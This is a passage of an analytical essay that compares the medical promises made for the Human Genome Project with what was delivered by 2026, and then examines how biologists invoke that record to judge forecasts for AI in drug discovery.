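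The steepest fall in cost began around January 2008, when sequencing centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of short fragments at once. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains that its later figures assume these fragments can be lined up by computer against an existing human sequence, so the new machines relied directly on the sequence the project had produced. *Leadership perspectives* (2025), from Illumina, the leading maker of the machines, puts the cost of a genome at around $20,000 in 2010, $1,000 in 2015 and $200 in August 2025. Collins's 2010 prediction that it would fall below $1,000 within three to five years was about right. In February 2026 a rival, Element Biosciences, announced a machine that can read a genome for $100, according to Human Progress' *San Diego startup goes toe-to-toe with gene-sequencing giant Illumina* (2026).

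A result that a doctor can use costs more than sequencing alone, because someone has to collect the sample, interpret the sequence and explain the result. UCL's *Generation Study Process and Impact Evaluation* (2025) put the full cost of screening a newborn in an English study at £1,208, of which 58 percent was for sequencing.

### Cancer drugs and tumour tests

The United States approved the leukaemia drug imatinib, sold as Gleevec, in May 2001, three months after the draft genome sequence was published. In its main trial, 83 percent of the patients who started on it were alive ten years later. Before imatinib, most people with this leukaemia died within several years unless a bone marrow transplant saved them. Imatinib is probably the best example of a drug aimed at a genetic fault, but the genome project doesn't deserve credit for it, since the research behind it goes back to 1960.

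The project has a better claim to vemurafenib, a drug for melanoma. In 2002 British researchers used the new sequence to look for faulty genes in tumours, and found that about two-thirds of the melanomas they tested had mutations in the gene BRAF. The drug reached the market nine years later, which is very fast. In a trial of 675 patients, 84 percent of those who took it were alive after six months, compared with 64 percent of those on chemotherapy. But the typical patient's cancer began to grow again after about five months, because a few of the tumour's cells usually survive the drug and multiply. Doctors now add a second drug, which delays the regrowth.

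Genetic tests have also spared many women chemotherapy. One test scores breast tumours by the activity of 21 genes. In a trial that enrolled more than 10,000 women and reported in 2018, researchers randomly assigned 6,711 women with middling scores to hormone treatment alone or with chemotherapy added. The two groups did about equally well, although some younger women benefited from the chemotherapy. Because the assignment was random, this is some of the strongest evidence for any genomic test.

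Sequencing every tumour and choosing a drug to match, as Collins and his colleagues had predicted for 2020, has a weaker record. Joyner and Paneth cited a randomised trial in which patients did no better when doctors chose their drugs this way, and a much larger American programme that had screened 6,000 patients without showing a benefit. The randomised trial mostly tested drugs outside their approved uses, so it isn't evidence against drugs that have already worked for a particular mutation in a particular cancer. But it does suggest that matching a drug to a tumour's mutation is often not enough to help the patient.

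Some drugs work wherever the tumour is. Larotrectinib, approved in 2018, shrank the tumours of 75 percent of the first 55 patients, who had many different cancers but all had a fault in the same small family of genes. Fewer than 1 percent of solid tumours have such a fault. Haslam, Kim and Prasad estimated that in 2020 about 14 percent of Americans with advanced cancer were eligible for a drug aimed at a genetic fault, and that about 7 percent would respond to one. Their estimates for 2006 were 5 and 3 percent.

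### Tests before birth

Prenatal blood screening for Down's syndrome became one of the most widely used genomic tests, but none of the famous forecasts mentioned it. During pregnancy, the placenta sheds fragments of DNA into the mother's blood. In 2008 two teams showed they could detect Down's syndrome by sequencing millions of these fragments and counting how many came from each chromosome. If a tenth of the fragments come from the placenta and the fetus has three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two, the blood will contain about 5 percent more fragments of that chromosome than usual. Laboratories need a human reference sequence to identify which chromosome each fragment came from.

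Companies began selling prenatal DNA tests for Down's syndrome in 2011. In a 2015 study of 15,841 pregnant women, the DNA test detected all 38 cases of Down's syndrome and gave nine false alarms, while the standard screening of the time detected 30 and gave 854. Fewer false alarms mean fewer women need a needle inserted into the womb to check the result. The tests are much less reliable for very rare conditions caused by small missing pieces of a chromosome, where many positive results are false.

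### Diagnosing rare diseases

Sequencing often gives families with an unexplained illness a diagnosis after years of searching. In a British pilot study of 2,183 families with rare diseases, published in 2021, whole-genome sequencing led to a diagnosis in 25 percent. A larger British and Irish study looked mainly at the protein-coding parts of the genome in 13,449 people with severe developmental disorders, most of them children, and by 2023 it had led to a diagnosis in about 41 percent. Many of these patients had already had other genetic tests.

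A diagnosis tells parents what to expect and whether another child is likely to be affected, but often there is no treatment. Joyner and Paneth also complained that laboratories often have to reclassify variants they first thought harmful, and that a variant found in sick families tends to look less dangerous once researchers test more healthy people.

Speed matters most in intensive care. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, recalled in KQED's *What Did Mapping The Genome Get Us?* that as a graduate student in the early 1990s he needed two months to read 1,000 letters of DNA. Hospitals can now read a sick baby's whole genome in about two days. In an American trial of 354 seriously ill infants, doctors gave half of the families their genome results within 15 days and the rest after 60. By day 60, 31 percent of the infants in the early group had a diagnosis and 21 percent had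 a change in care, about twice the rates in the other group. The trial found no difference in survival, though it was too small to rule one out.

### Drugs from rare mutations

The cholesterol drugs that block PCSK9 reached the market in 2015. French researchers had linked the gene to very high cholesterol in 2003, shortly before the Dallas team found the mutations that disable it. In a trial of 27,564 patients with cardiovascular disease, one of these drugs, evolocumab, cut "bad" cholesterol by 59 percent. Over about two years, 9.8 percent of those who took it had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 11.3 percent on placebo. Doctors had to treat about 67 people for that long to prevent one event, and the drug didn't reduce deaths from cardiovascular disease.

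That is a much smaller benefit than the 88 percent lower risk among African Americans born with a disabled copy. Those carriers had low cholesterol all their lives, whereas the patients in the trial started treatment after decades of damage. The 88 percent estimate was also uncertain, because it was based on a single case of heart disease among 85 carriers. A later trial tested evolocumab in people at high risk who had not yet had a heart attack or stroke. The drug cut heart attacks, strokes and deaths from coronary disease by a quarter over about four and a half years, according to results released in late 2025.

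Patients with cystic fibrosis waited longer. Scientists found the gene in 1989, but the first highly effective drug for most patients, a combination called Trikafta, came only in October 2019. It helps the faulty protein fold, reach the surface of the cell and work there. In a trial of 403 patients, it raised a standard measure of lung function by 14 percentage points and cut serious flare-ups by 63 percent. About nine in ten patients have a mutation it can treat, but the drug is expensive.

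### Gene therapy and gene editing

Gene therapy recovered from its early disasters late in Collins and Jegalian's window of 2010 to 2020. American regulators approved a treatment for one form of inherited blindness in December 2017 and one for spinal muscular atrophy, which in its severe form kills most babies before the age of two, in May 2019. In the main trial of the second treatment, 20 of 22 babies were alive at 14 months and could breathe without permanent help from a machine, compared with about a quarter of untreated babies in an earlier study. But the treatment came 24 years after scientists found the gene, and a single dose cost $2.1 million.

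In November 2023 Britain became the first country to approve a treatment that uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR, called Casgevy. It treats sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them, destroy the remaining bone marrow with chemotherapy and return the edited cells. In the main sickle cell trial, 29 of the 31 patients with enough follow-up had no severe pain crisis for at least a year.

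Casgevy treats sickle cell disease without repairing the mutation. It disrupts a switch that controls a gene called BCL11A, which restarts production of the haemoglobin that people make before birth. This form does the same job as adult haemoglobin and doesn't cause sickling. Genome-wide association studies in 2007 and 2008 revealed BCL11A's role by comparing people with high and low levels of fetal haemoglobin. The method, which critics called useless for medicine, thus supplied the target for one of medicine's most impressive treatments, which arrived about 15 years later. The treatment costs about $2 million and takes months, and by late 2025 fewer than a hundred people had received it outside trials.

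KJ Muldoon, born in Pennsylvania in August 2024, became the first person to receive a gene-editing treatment designed for one patient. He had severe CPS1 deficiency, in which the liver can't clear ammonia from the blood. About half of babies with the disease die in early infancy, according to *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*. *CRISPR Technology* explains that a single wrong letter in KJ's DNA made his cells stop partway through building the CPS1 enzyme.

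Within six months, a team in Philadelphia and its partners made a base editor, which changes one DNA letter into another, and packed it in fatty particles that travel to the liver. KJ received his first dose in late February 2025 and follow-up doses in March and April, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *World's First Patient Treated with Personalized CRISPR Gene Editing Therapy*. In the seven weeks after the first dose, he could eat more protein, and doctors halved his medication. He got through viral infections, which can be dangerous for children with his condition, and had no serious side effects.

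KJ's case matters mainly as evidence that a team can make such a drug quickly. It can't show how well the treatment works in general, because it involved one patient and no comparison group, and KJ still needed some medication. Only a short guide molecule has to change from one patient to the next, and according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Researchers Behind Personalized CRISPR Therapy Plan Launch New Type Clinical Trial*, the FDA agreed to trial designs that count all the versions as a single drug. Scientific American reported that the doctors planned to treat at least five more children. In February 2026 the FDA announced a "plausible mechanism" framework for such treatments. The hospital expects one trial could cover seven different disorders of the same kind. These are mostly liver diseases, because the particles reach the liver much more easily than the brain or the muscles.

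### Screening newborns

KJ was already ill when doctors found his mutation. Several programmes now sequence apparently healthy babies to catch treatable diseases before symptoms start. England's Generation Study, the largest with published counts, aims to recruit 100,000 newborns and looks for 209 conditions in 463 genes, according to *Assessment of the variant prioritization strategy for genomic newborn screening*. It had recruited more than 75,000 parents and returned over 56,000 results by the latest count, in the MPS Society's *Generation Study update*. More than 180 of those results showed a suspected condition.

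That is about one baby in 310, roughly a third of the 1 percent that the programme expects, according to Genomics England's *Results*. It is also lower than the rate of about one in 180 implied by ISRCTN's *The Generation Study* (2023), which says that about 3,000 babies a year in England are born with one of some 200 treatable genetic conditions. Either that estimate is too high or the screening misses many cases. The second explanation is plausible because laboratories report only variants that they are fairly sure cause disease.

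A suspected condition also needs further tests to confirm it. Among the 18,533 children in UCL's evaluation, 65 had a suspected condition and 26 had a confirmed one, though some of the others may still have been waiting for tests. At £1,208 a baby, with one suspected case in every 310 babies, the cost is about £375,000 per suspected case. That might be worth paying if early treatment saves a child from death or lifelong disability. One baby in the study began treatment for a rare eye cancer earlier than would otherwise have been likely, according to Genomics England's *Baby with rare eye cancer diagnosed and receiving lifechanging treatment earlier*. UCL's final analysis of the children's health is due by March 2028.

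The American GUARDIAN study reported a much higher rate. Of its first 4,000 newborns, 120 had a confirmed condition, and standard screening had caught only ten of them, according to NewYork-Presbyterian's *In Pioneering Study, Gene Technology Outperforms Standard Newborn Screening Tests* (2024). But 92 of the 120 had G6PD deficiency, a common enzyme shortage that is usually harmless if the child avoids certain foods and drugs. Standard screening had missed 18 of the 28 babies with other conditions. A bone marrow transplant saved one of them, who had an otherwise fatal immune deficiency. GUARDIAN also aims to screen 100,000 babies, and had screened over 14,000 by December 2024, according to Illumina's *Programs around the globe bring newborn screening into the Genome Era* (2024).

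The share of babies who get a worrying result depends heavily on which genes and variants a programme reports. *A Genomic Sequencing Approach to Newborn Mass Screening and Its Opportunities* reports at least one possible diagnosis in 13 percent of 4,054 newborns tested for 521 genes, about 40 times the English rate. Reporting more genes and variants finds more sick babies but also worries more parents whose children may never fall ill. Collins described the same problem for haemochromatosis in 1999.

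No country yet requires sequencing as a first test for all newborns, according to *Integrating the Genomic Revolution into Newborn Screening*. England hopes to offer it to every baby by 2035 (Digital Health, *Major genomics data study hits recruitment milestone*, 2026). In January 2026, the BEACONS project in the United States chose the public screening programmes of six states and Puerto Rico as its sites, and it will test newborns for 777 conditions (Zhang, *BEACONS Newborn Genome Screening Study Selects Seven Sites, Finalizes Gene List*, 2026).

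### What polygenic scores can do

Companies began selling genetic risk reports for common diseases to the public in November 2007, more than two years before Collins's deadline of 2010. The reports cost about $1,000 and required a saliva sample, but they used a few variants per disease and predicted very little.

A modern polygenic score estimates a person's genetic risk by adding up the small effects of many variants, each multiplied by the number of risky letters the person carries at that spot (0, 1 or 2). In 2018 researchers in Boston published a score for coronary disease that used 6.6 million variants. In a large British database, the 8 percent of people with the highest scores had at least three times everyone else's odds of coronary disease. With a 2023 score, a fifth of people had about three times the odds of those with scores in the middle.

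John, the patient in Collins's lecture, had 2.5 times the average risk, from variants in a couple of genes. The score's threefold increase is not necessarily larger, because it is an odds ratio, measured among mostly middle-aged people, few of whom had heart disease yet. If the average lifetime risk is 28 percent, as in John's case, tripling the odds raises it to about 54 percent, compared with the 70 percent that Collins imagined for John. A score is still much more useful as a warning than any single common variant, and it can be calculated at birth.

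However, polygenic scores are poor at picking out the people who will fall ill. Each standard deviation increase in the 2023 score multiplies the odds of heart disease by about 2.14. If the scores of patients and healthy people both follow bell curves of the same width, the two curves are ln(2.14), or 0.76, standard deviations apart. A cut-off that flagged 5 percent of healthy people would then catch only about 19 percent of future patients. In a British study of more than 350,000 people, adding a polygenic score to the usual risk factors raised the c index from 0.76 to 0.78. Most scores also work less well for people of African ancestry, because most participants in the underlying studies had European ancestry.

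Telling people their genetic risk score seems to change what doctors prescribe more than how patients live. A trial at the Mayo Clinic gave about 200 people either a standard estimate of their heart risk or one that included genetic risk. Six months later, 39 percent of those told their genetic risk were taking statins, compared with 22 percent of the others, and their "bad" cholesterol was about 9 milligrams per decilitre lower. The two groups' diet and exercise didn't differ. In a trial of 956 British blood donors, learning their genetic risk of heart disease didn't make people more active either. These trials and the 18 earlier studies that Joyner and Paneth cited make John's sudden decision to quit smoking look unlikely, though the prediction that he would take preventive drugs was a good guess. In older trials, statins reduced coronary events by 48 percent among people with the highest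 genetic risk and by 13 percent among those with the lowest.

Scores may be more useful for deciding whom to screen for cancer. British researchers invited men in the top tenth of genetic risk for prostate cancer to have a scan and a biopsy, and found cancer in 187 of the 468 who had them. But the study had no comparison group, and many prostate cancers never cause harm. A randomised trial of about 28,000 American women, published in December 2025, compared yearly mammograms with a schedule based on genes and other risk factors. Advanced cancers were no more common among women on the risk-based schedule, but those women had no fewer biopsies. None of these trials has shown that a polygenic score saves lives.

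### Matching drugs to patients

Pharmacogenomic tests work very well for a few drugs. The HIV drug abacavir can cause a dangerous immune reaction in people with a certain genetic variant. In a trial of 1,956 patients published in 2008, confirmed reactions occurred in 2.7 percent of those treated without a test and in none of those tested first. Testing is now standard before treatment. Since 2020 European regulators have also recommended testing before some common chemotherapy drugs, which can kill patients who can't break them down.

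Collins had expected such tests to become routine for many medicines. A trial of a 12-gene test, published in 2023, enrolled nearly 7,000 patients in seven European countries. Among patients with a variant that called for a change of drug or dose, 21 percent of those whose doctors used the results had a significant side effect, compared with 28 percent of those treated as usual. The difference was about as large across all patients in the study, most of whom had no reason to change their treatment, which weakens the evidence for testing. Patients also knew which group they were in, which may have affected what they reported.

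Most doctors rarely order genetic tests to guide prescribing. In a survey of more than 10,000 American doctors published in 2012, nearly all agreed that genes affect how patients respond to drugs, but only 13 percent had ordered a test in the previous six months and only 10 percent felt well enough informed. Use has grown since then, mainly in cancer care, in some hospitals that test patients in advance, and for the few drugs where a mistake can be fatal.

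### Drugs with genetic support

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, 2024) asked whether a link between a gene and a disease makes a drug more likely to succeed. They used a commercial database to list 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease that companies had worked on since 2000. They gathered 81,939 links between genes and traits from catalogues of single-gene diseases and genome-wide association studies.

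A combination counted as having genetic support if researchers had linked the gene for the target to the same disease or a very similar one. (Minikel and colleagues scored the similarity of diseases from 0 to 1 and required at least 0.8.) Only 7.3 percent of the combinations qualified. They then calculated:

relative success = share of supported combinations that got from Phase 1 to the market ÷ share of unsupported combinations that did

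Drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. Roughly 10 percent of programmes that enter clinical trials win approval, so the ratio implies a success rate of about 23 percent with genetic support and 9 percent without. Three in four supported programmes would still fail, but a company that could more than double its success rate would save a great deal of money. Genetic support made the most difference in Phases 2 and 3, when researchers test whether a drug works, as one would expect if the genetic evidence identifies real causes of disease.

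The ratio was 3.7 for evidence from single-gene diseases. It was lower, though still above 2, for evidence from genome-wide studies, probably in part because researchers are less sure which gene is responsible. The size of a variant's effect on the disease made no detectable difference to the ratio, which supports Collins's old argument that even a variant with a weak effect can point to a good drug target.

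The study looked back at drugs that companies had mostly chosen for other reasons, and in most cases the genetic evidence came later. That makes it less likely that companies just pushed supported drugs harder. But it also means that the genome project wasn't responsible for most of these successes, and that nobody has shown how well companies do when they start from the genetics. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* made this last point about earlier studies of this kind. *ct-validation*, from October 2026, adds that the 2.6 figure is hard to reproduce because it depends on proprietary data. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) had also found that drugs with genetic support were more than twice as likely to be approved when the responsible gene was clear.

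The 23 percent success rate covers only drugs that have reached clinical trials, and most genes linked to a disease never become the target of such a drug. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that 4 of the 19 genes behind single-gene forms of the disease or related syndromes were targets of drugs on the market. Among the 862 genes from genome-wide studies, they found only three more. Companies had tried about 1 percent of all gene-disease pairs with genetic support.

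Timing explains part of this. Drug programmes that did start from human genetics took an average of 13 years to get from the genetic finding to the first trial, and 21 years from the finding to approval. At that pace, a drug based on a 2007 discovery would be approved in about 2028.

### A scorecard of the promises

The table shows how far the main promises of 1999 to 2001 had been kept by December 2026. Where a promise gave a range of dates, the delay is measured from the latest one. For promises that were only partly kept or not kept, the delay is the number of years overdue.

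| Promise | Due | Verdict | Delay | The genome project's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists finish the sequence | 2002 | Kept late, in 2003 | 1 year | Undisputed |
| Researchers begin to find genes for some of the most common illnesses | 2006 to 2008 | Kept on time | None | Large, but they also needed new chips and DNA from thousands of patients |
| Anyone can learn their genetic risks for common illnesses | 2010 | Kept on time, though the early reports predicted little | None | Large |
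| Predictive tests for many common conditions | 2010 | Partly kept: good scores date from about 2018, and few doctors use them | 16 years | Large |
| A patient like John gets preventive drugs fitted to his genes | 2010 | Partly kept | 16 years | Disputed: cholesterol and family history already identify many such patients |
| Tests show who will respond to a drug | About 2010 | Partly kept, mainly for cancer | 16 years | Disputed: some of the tests are older than the sequence |
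| Scientists understand the genetic basis of most diseases | 2010 | Partly kept: yes for thousands of single-gene diseases, no for common ones | 16 years | Large |
| Prediction of disease risk and drug response reaches mainstream medicine | About 2011 | Partly kept | 15 years | Large |
| Gene therapy is a common treatment for a small set of conditions | 2010 to 2020 | Kept on time, barely | None | Disputed: the main obstacle was getting genes into cells |
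| Drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure without significant side effects | About 2019 | Not kept | 7 years | None |
| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness | 2020 | Not kept | 6 years | Small: the best new diabetes drugs came from other research |
| Every tumour gets a molecular fingerprint that guides treatment | 2020 | Partly kept | 6 years | Large for the tests, disputed for older drugs |
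| A complete transformation of treatment | 2015 to 2020 | Not kept | 6 years | Disputed |
| A revolution in medicine for most or all diseases | None | Not kept so far | Can't be dated | Disputed |
| Cancer deaths fall to zero | "During our lifetimes" | Not kept so far: about 1,700 Americans die of cancer each day | Can't be dated | Disputed |
| Average life span reaches 90 to 95 | 2050 | Not yet due: 79 in the United States in 2024 | None yet | Too early to judge |

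Some of these verdicts could go the other way. Gene therapy arguably wasn't a "common treatment" for anything in 2020, although it was becoming one for babies with spinal muscular atrophy. A generous judge might also count the new diabetes drugs. Semaglutide and its relatives transformed the treatment of diabetes and obesity at about the time Collins had predicted, but they came from decades of work on gut hormones.

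All three fixed-date promises marked "not kept" concern treatment, and two are specifically about common diseases. Of the three kept on time, two are about what scientists would find or sell, and one is about treating a few rare conditions.

How much credit the project deserves depends on what would have happened without it. Imatinib would have arrived anyway. The clue to PCSK9 came from unusual families, but having the sequence helped researchers find the gene and study its variants much faster. Urnov, who helped make KJ's treatment, says it wouldn't have happened without Venter's work. He is right in that the team had to read KJ's genome cheaply and compare it with a reference. But somebody would surely have sequenced the human genome sooner or later, so the project probably brought such treatments forward by some unknown number of years.

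## How biologists have turned the genome record against AI forecasts

In April 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI could put the end of disease within reach in the next decade, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. He had shared a Nobel Prize the year before for AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He also said that designing a single drug takes an average of ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI could "maybe" cut the time to months or even weeks.

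As in the speeches of June 2000, a scientist who had just done something many of his colleagues thought was decades away predicted what it would do for the sick. If people are still dying of cancer in 2035, Hassabis can reply that he spoke only of what could be within reach, much as Venter spoke of "the potential" to end cancer deaths. His figures for drug design also need some care, because the usual estimate of ten years for a new drug includes several years of clinical trials, which don't get shorter when a computer designs the molecule in a week.

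Hassabis also founded Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. In May 2026 the company announced that it had raised $2.1 billion, roughly a third of what the Human Genome Project cost after inflation (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Thrive Capital led the investors, who included Google's parent company Alphabet, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the UK Sovereign AI Fund. The company's home page, *Solve all disease*, describes its leading drug programmes as "now advancing towards the clinic", so the investors were paying for future results. In August Hassabis announced that he would spend more time on the company. In a post quoted in *Cure all disease* (2026), he wrote that it was time for AI to "prove its unequivocal value to the world" by helping to cure diseases like cancer.

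### The genome card

Writers had compared medical AI with the genome project years before Hassabis's interview. USA Today's *Artificial intelligence won’t solve all of medicine’s great problems*, from around 2020, accurately quoted Collins's forecast of "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" and summed up the hopes of the time as "one gene, one problem, one solution". That summary caricatures what Collins believed, though it may fairly describe what many newspaper readers believed.

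Health News for Lives' *A machine-versus-doctors fixation masks important questions about artificial intelligence* (2020) begins by telling readers to bring their genome card to their next appointment. The card comes from a 1996 *Los Angeles Times* article, whose author imagined that by 2020 an emergency doctor would find one on a disoriented patient, search the patient's DNA, diagnose the problem and send the patient for a gene-therapy cure. The biologist Ari Berkowitz retold the story in Genetic Literacy Project's *Despite 'hope and hype', genome sequencing hasn't given us revolutionary medical treatments* (2020).

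Berkowitz blamed incentives for biologists and journalists "to tell simple stories". In the article, the journalist applied this diagnosis to AI, where the simple story at the time was that computers beat doctors. Berkowitz himself was writing about genes, so he doesn't count as a biologist who used the genome project against AI, although it would be easy to cite him as one.

The main example was a Google program for reading mammograms, which several news outlets had reported as outperforming doctors. The researchers had tested it on cancers that a radiologist had already spotted and a biopsy had confirmed. They hadn't tested whether it could help doctors distinguish tumours that need treatment from those that don't, which is what matters to a patient. The radiologist Hugh Harvey pointed out that about 400 AI companies had sprung up in five years, while no radiologists had lost their jobs.

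Better evidence has since come from a Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, in which screening with AI support found 29 percent more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. This answers the complaint that nobody had tried such programs in real clinics, but only partly answers the complaint about treatment, because some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm.

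### A structural biologist's two predictions

In 2022 *Prospect* magazine compared AlphaFold with the genome project. The first full version of the argument by a working biologist was an essay from around October 2023 by Esben Lorentzen, a structural biologist, and Casper Bruun Jensen, an anthropologist who studies science. AlphaFold does by computer what Lorentzen's field had done for decades by growing crystals and firing X-rays at them.

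They accepted that the technology worked, noting that AlphaFold scored 92.4 out of 100 in a 2020 contest to predict protein shapes and that its makers had released more than 200 million predicted structures by the summer of 2022. They predicted that AI would not revolutionise drug design, but that good models of protein structures would transform biomedical research within five years.

The negative prediction depends mainly on Lorentzen and Jensen's claim that ignorance of a protein's structure is rarely the main obstacle to making an effective drug. If a drug takes twelve years to develop, and working out the shape of its target takes one of them, a program that does this in an afternoon still leaves eleven years of work.

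They added that most diseases involve many interacting components, as the genome project had made clear. Even when a single mutation causes a disease, it often changes the protein's shape, movement or stability only slightly, which gives a drug no obvious place to act. The 30-year wait for Trikafta, the cystic fibrosis drug, partly supports them. But Trikafta works by helping a misfolded protein fold, which shows that drugs can sometimes correct this kind of fault. A better model of the protein might help chemists find the next such drug sooner.

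Lorentzen and Jensen drew their positive prediction from what sequencing had done for biology. The genome project's leaders expected to fill in the details of a map whose main features they already knew. Instead, cheap sequencing revealed a world of unknown microorganisms, which the essay compares to what the first microscopes revealed. Thousands of scientists now use the sequence databases every day. Lorentzen and Jensen expected AlphaFold's structures to be used just as routinely and to change which experiments people think of doing.

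Their historical claims are weaker than their biological ones. They attributed the failure of the medical promises to the unexpected microorganisms, but diabetes drugs were late because hundreds of weak variants affect the disease, and microbes had little to do with it. They also wrote that Collins promised tests and treatments for common diseases within a decade. In his lecture, Collins promised tests and better use of existing drugs by 2010, but warned that new therapies would take many more years. Their verdict that the project failed medically was already becoming dated. About a month after they wrote, Britain approved Casgevy, the sickle cell treatment whose target came from genome-wide association studies.

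The essay also moves rather quickly from AlphaFold to AI in general. If the hard part of making a drug is choosing the right protein to target, a system that predicts protein shapes won't help much, but one that chose better targets would. Nothing in the essay shows that AI can't do that. So the argument is strong against the idea that AlphaFold alone will lead to many new drugs, but much weaker as a forecast about every later system. The forecast will also be hard to check, because Lorentzen and Jensen didn't specify what would count as a revolution in drug design.

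Some cancer specialists have since made a related admission about their own field. *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology* reports interviews with experts about using machine learning to fit treatment to each patient's cancer. One of them said of genomic oncology, "We overpromised in comparison to what can be delivered today." Participants also complained that researchers oversell cures to secure funding. One wanted people to promote machine learning as an evolution in medicine instead of a revolution. These people expected machine learning to help, and they took from genomics a lesson about how to talk about it.

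### Reid and the 55-year series

Two weeks after Isomorphic announced its funding, the geneticist Jeffrey Reid replied in *Only a Constellation of Stars* (Reid, 2026). Reid co-founded the Regeneron Genetics Center, which sequences the DNA of large numbers of people to find drug targets for the pharmaceutical company Regeneron. His title comes from Clinton's remark in June 2000 that our children's children might know cancer only as a constellation of stars. Reid described Hassabis's promise to solve all disease as the latest in a 55-year series of such promises by respected institutions. He wrote that none of them had delivered, though most had produced "real, albeit mundane progress". A series of that length would begin in 1971, when President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act.

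Reid made his scientific objection through a joke about the company's name. In topology, a coffee cup and a doughnut count as the same shape because one can be smoothly deformed into the other. In his view, the name implies that AI drug design and biology are equivalent in this way, so that solving one solves the other. But predicting a protein's structure is a problem in chemistry and geometry, while curing disease also requires physiology, immunology, pharmacology and clinical trial design.

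Reid was describing the same bottleneck as Lorentzen and Jensen, and he had spent twelve years working on the other steps. He said his centre had set out to do roughly what Isomorphic now proposes, which is to use large-scale data and computing to guide drug discovery. It had sequenced the protein-coding parts of a million people's genomes by early 2020 and was approaching three million by May 2026. By his count, it had given Regeneron more than forty new drug targets and treatment programmes. One target, ANGPTL3, led to a drug for an inherited form of high cholesterol that American regulators approved in 2021.

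Reid therefore offers little support for the view that the genome project was a medical failure. He called his centre "an unqualified success", and it couldn't have existed without cheap sequencing. He objects to the promises made for the project. When his centre opened in 2014, it promised only to make wider use of genetics in defining drug targets and improving how companies develop drugs. It never said it would cure all disease. He described the centre's aims as "verbs you can audit".

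He has a point, but modestly worded promises are also easy to keep. A centre that found one good target in twelve years could claim to have expanded the use of genetics. Collins's forecasts were more informative because he named diseases and years, so everyone could see where he was wrong. "Solve all disease" includes neither, and it would still count as unfulfilled if a company cured nine diseases out of ten. Reid's unbroken run of failures is therefore less damning than it sounds, because it gives little idea of how much good the next attempt might do.

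Reid didn't accuse anyone of lying. "The question isn't character. It's incentive architecture," he wrote, and he included himself. The contrast between his centre and Isomorphic fits this explanation. The centre belonged to a company that already sold drugs and could pay for the work, whereas Isomorphic had to persuade outsiders to provide $2.1 billion, which Reid thinks they did partly because of the promise. But grand language appeared in the centre's work too. In *When The Student Is A Computer*, a post for Regeneron, Reid (2018) wrote that most machine-learning methods are much narrower than the hype suggests, but he did so under a subheading with the phrase "a scientific revolution in genomics".

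People who have an incentive to exaggerate can also be right. Venter had a company to finance when he promised to sequence the human genome in three years, and he had a draft in about two.

### Doubts with other origins

Several well-known critics of AI in biology reach similar conclusions without relying on the genome project's promises. One is Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University. His 2026 essay *AI badly needs a dose of skepticism* praised chatbots and described how ChatGPT wrote a short program in seconds that would have taken him at least half an hour. But it criticized a set of AI models trained on huge quantities of DNA, whose makers say the models can predict the effects of almost any mutation.

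Salzberg thinks this is biologically implausible. A heart cell and a neuron contain identical DNA but behave completely differently, so a model needs more than the DNA to predict what a gene will do. This is a good objection to models that learn from DNA alone, but a weaker one to models also trained on measurements from many types of cell, because these can make separate predictions for the heart and the brain.

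Salzberg also calls the claims largely unfalsifiable, but a laboratory could test them on a random sample of mutations. The genome has three billion letters, each of which can change into three others, so nobody will test all nine billion possible single-letter mutations. If a model's makers say it is right 90 percent of the time, however, testing 1,000 mutations chosen at random would measure its accuracy to within about two percentage points. Salzberg's stronger complaint is that nobody has independently verified the predictions in the recent papers. Until somebody does, readers can't tell whether the models work on new data.

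Salzberg's last complaint is that AI researchers start with a tool and go looking for problems, like people with a beautiful new hammer. Emmert-Streib and colleagues used the same image for the genome project, and also objected that the project had tested no hypothesis. The two criticisms are somewhat similar, though Salzberg's comes from his idea of good science and his years of writing about homeopathy and acupuncture.

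Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes a widely read blog on the drug industry, bases his doubts on experience with drugs. In an interview a year before Hassabis appeared on *60 Minutes*, he said of AI, "I'm a short-term pessimist and a long-term optimist" (BioCentury, *How Derek Lowe made a blog about drug development popular*, 2024). He thinks AI is worst at the problems the industry most wants to solve, such as choosing the right target and predicting whether a drug will be toxic in people.

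Lowe's position resembles the "First Law of Technology" that Collins cited in 2010, but it is more useful because it gives a reason for the delay. It also suggests what evidence would change his mind. A system that reliably predicted toxicity in people would address one of the problems he considers hard, but a faster way to design molecules would not.

Chemists had raised the same issue as soon as AlphaFold became famous. Chemistry World's *Has the protein folding problem been solved?* argued that proteins with very similar structures can behave differently, and that many proteins have regions with no fixed shape. It also warned that the biggest hurdles in drug discovery usually come before anyone needs a structure, because the chosen target is often wrong. These objections don't depend on what Collins or Clinton said in 2000.

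### Four claims inside one comparison

People who cite the genome project against AI can mean quite different things. The table separates four claims that often travel together.

| Claim | Who makes it about AI | Support from the genome project | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders exaggerate | USA Today; a cancer specialist in the precision oncology interviews | Collins told reporters to count on a transformation of treatment | Insiders were right about sequencing and too cautious about protein shapes |
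| Biology is more complex than its data | Lorentzen and Jensen; Salzberg, without the genome project | Researchers expected five to ten diabetes genes, or a few more, and found 611 regions | Says nothing about AI outside biology |
| Tools do not equal outcomes | Lorentzen and Jensen; Reid | The sequence was ready in 2003, and by 2010 most patients had noticed nothing | Some of the tools did lead to treatments, after 15 years or so |
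| Money shapes promises | Reid | Celera's business needed drug companies to expect results soon | Celera also kept its promise about sequencing |

These objections give sceptics reason to doubt different forecasts. A sceptic who thinks only that money shapes promises should distrust a forecast in an Isomorphic slogan, but would have no reason to distrust the same forecast from a retired chemist with no shares. If the objection is that biology is too complex for the available data, the sceptic should doubt both equally.

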